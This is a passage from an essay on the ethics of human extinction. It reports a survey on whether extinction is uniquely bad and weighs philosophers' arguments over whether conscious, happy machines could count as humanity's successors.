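Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested ordinary people's views in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), a set of studies with 2,507 participants in Britain and the United States. They adapted a thought experiment by Parfit that compares three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people but from which humanity recovers, and one that kills everyone.

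Nearly everyone agrees that the third outcome, in which everybody dies, is the worst. The researchers asked people which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying, or the one between 80 per cent and everybody dying. With eight billion people, the first difference is 6.4 billion deaths and the second is 1.6 billion, so someone who counts only deaths should choose the first. People who choose the second think extinction is uniquely bad, presumably because it also ends the human future.

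Different groups of participants read different versions:

| Version | Share who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | about 23% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | about 44% |
| Catastrophe makes people infertile but kills nobody | about 47% |
| Participants are reminded of the long-term consequences | about 50% |
| Humanity will have a wonderful future if it survives | about 77% |

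In the basic version, most people seem to have focused on the victims. When the victims were animals, or when nobody died, more people thought about the loss of the species. When survival meant a very good future, about three-quarters thought losing that future was worse than the deaths of most people alive.

The last result could give successionists some encouragement, since it suggests that people care how good the future would be and not only whether it contains humans. But the good future in the experiment was a human one, and participants may have valued it because their descendants would be there. The study doesn't show whether they would have felt the same about a wonderful future for machines. The infertility result poses a difficulty for Shiller's painless version of extinction. Removing the deaths didn't make people indifferent to the end of humanity, which became the main thing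 left to object to.

### If both sides agreed about the facts

Suppose we knew that the machines would be conscious, kinder than we are and much happier. Suppose also that nobody would be killed or forced to do anything, and that the last humans would die of old age in great comfort. Most of the objections would then disappear, and Page might consider the argument settled.

Shiller's opponents could still deny that we owe anything to beings who don't exist. Most people think that a couple who could have a happy child have no duty to do so. If so, it's hard to see why humanity should have a duty to produce happy machines. Shiller can answer that somebody will live on the planet in either case, so we are choosing between two populations. If a couple are going to have a child anyway, and could easily wait a month to avoid passing on a serious illness, they seem to have a reason to wait, even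 though they would then have a different child. But that couple will love whichever child they have, whereas humanity would be choosing between its own descendants and somebody else.

More facts can't settle whether machines would really be somebody else. They would know our languages, our jokes and our history, and might mourn us. Sutton thinks it is up to us whether to count them as family. If he is right, two people could agree about everything the machines will ever do and still disagree about whether the last human death would end the family or only an early stage of it.
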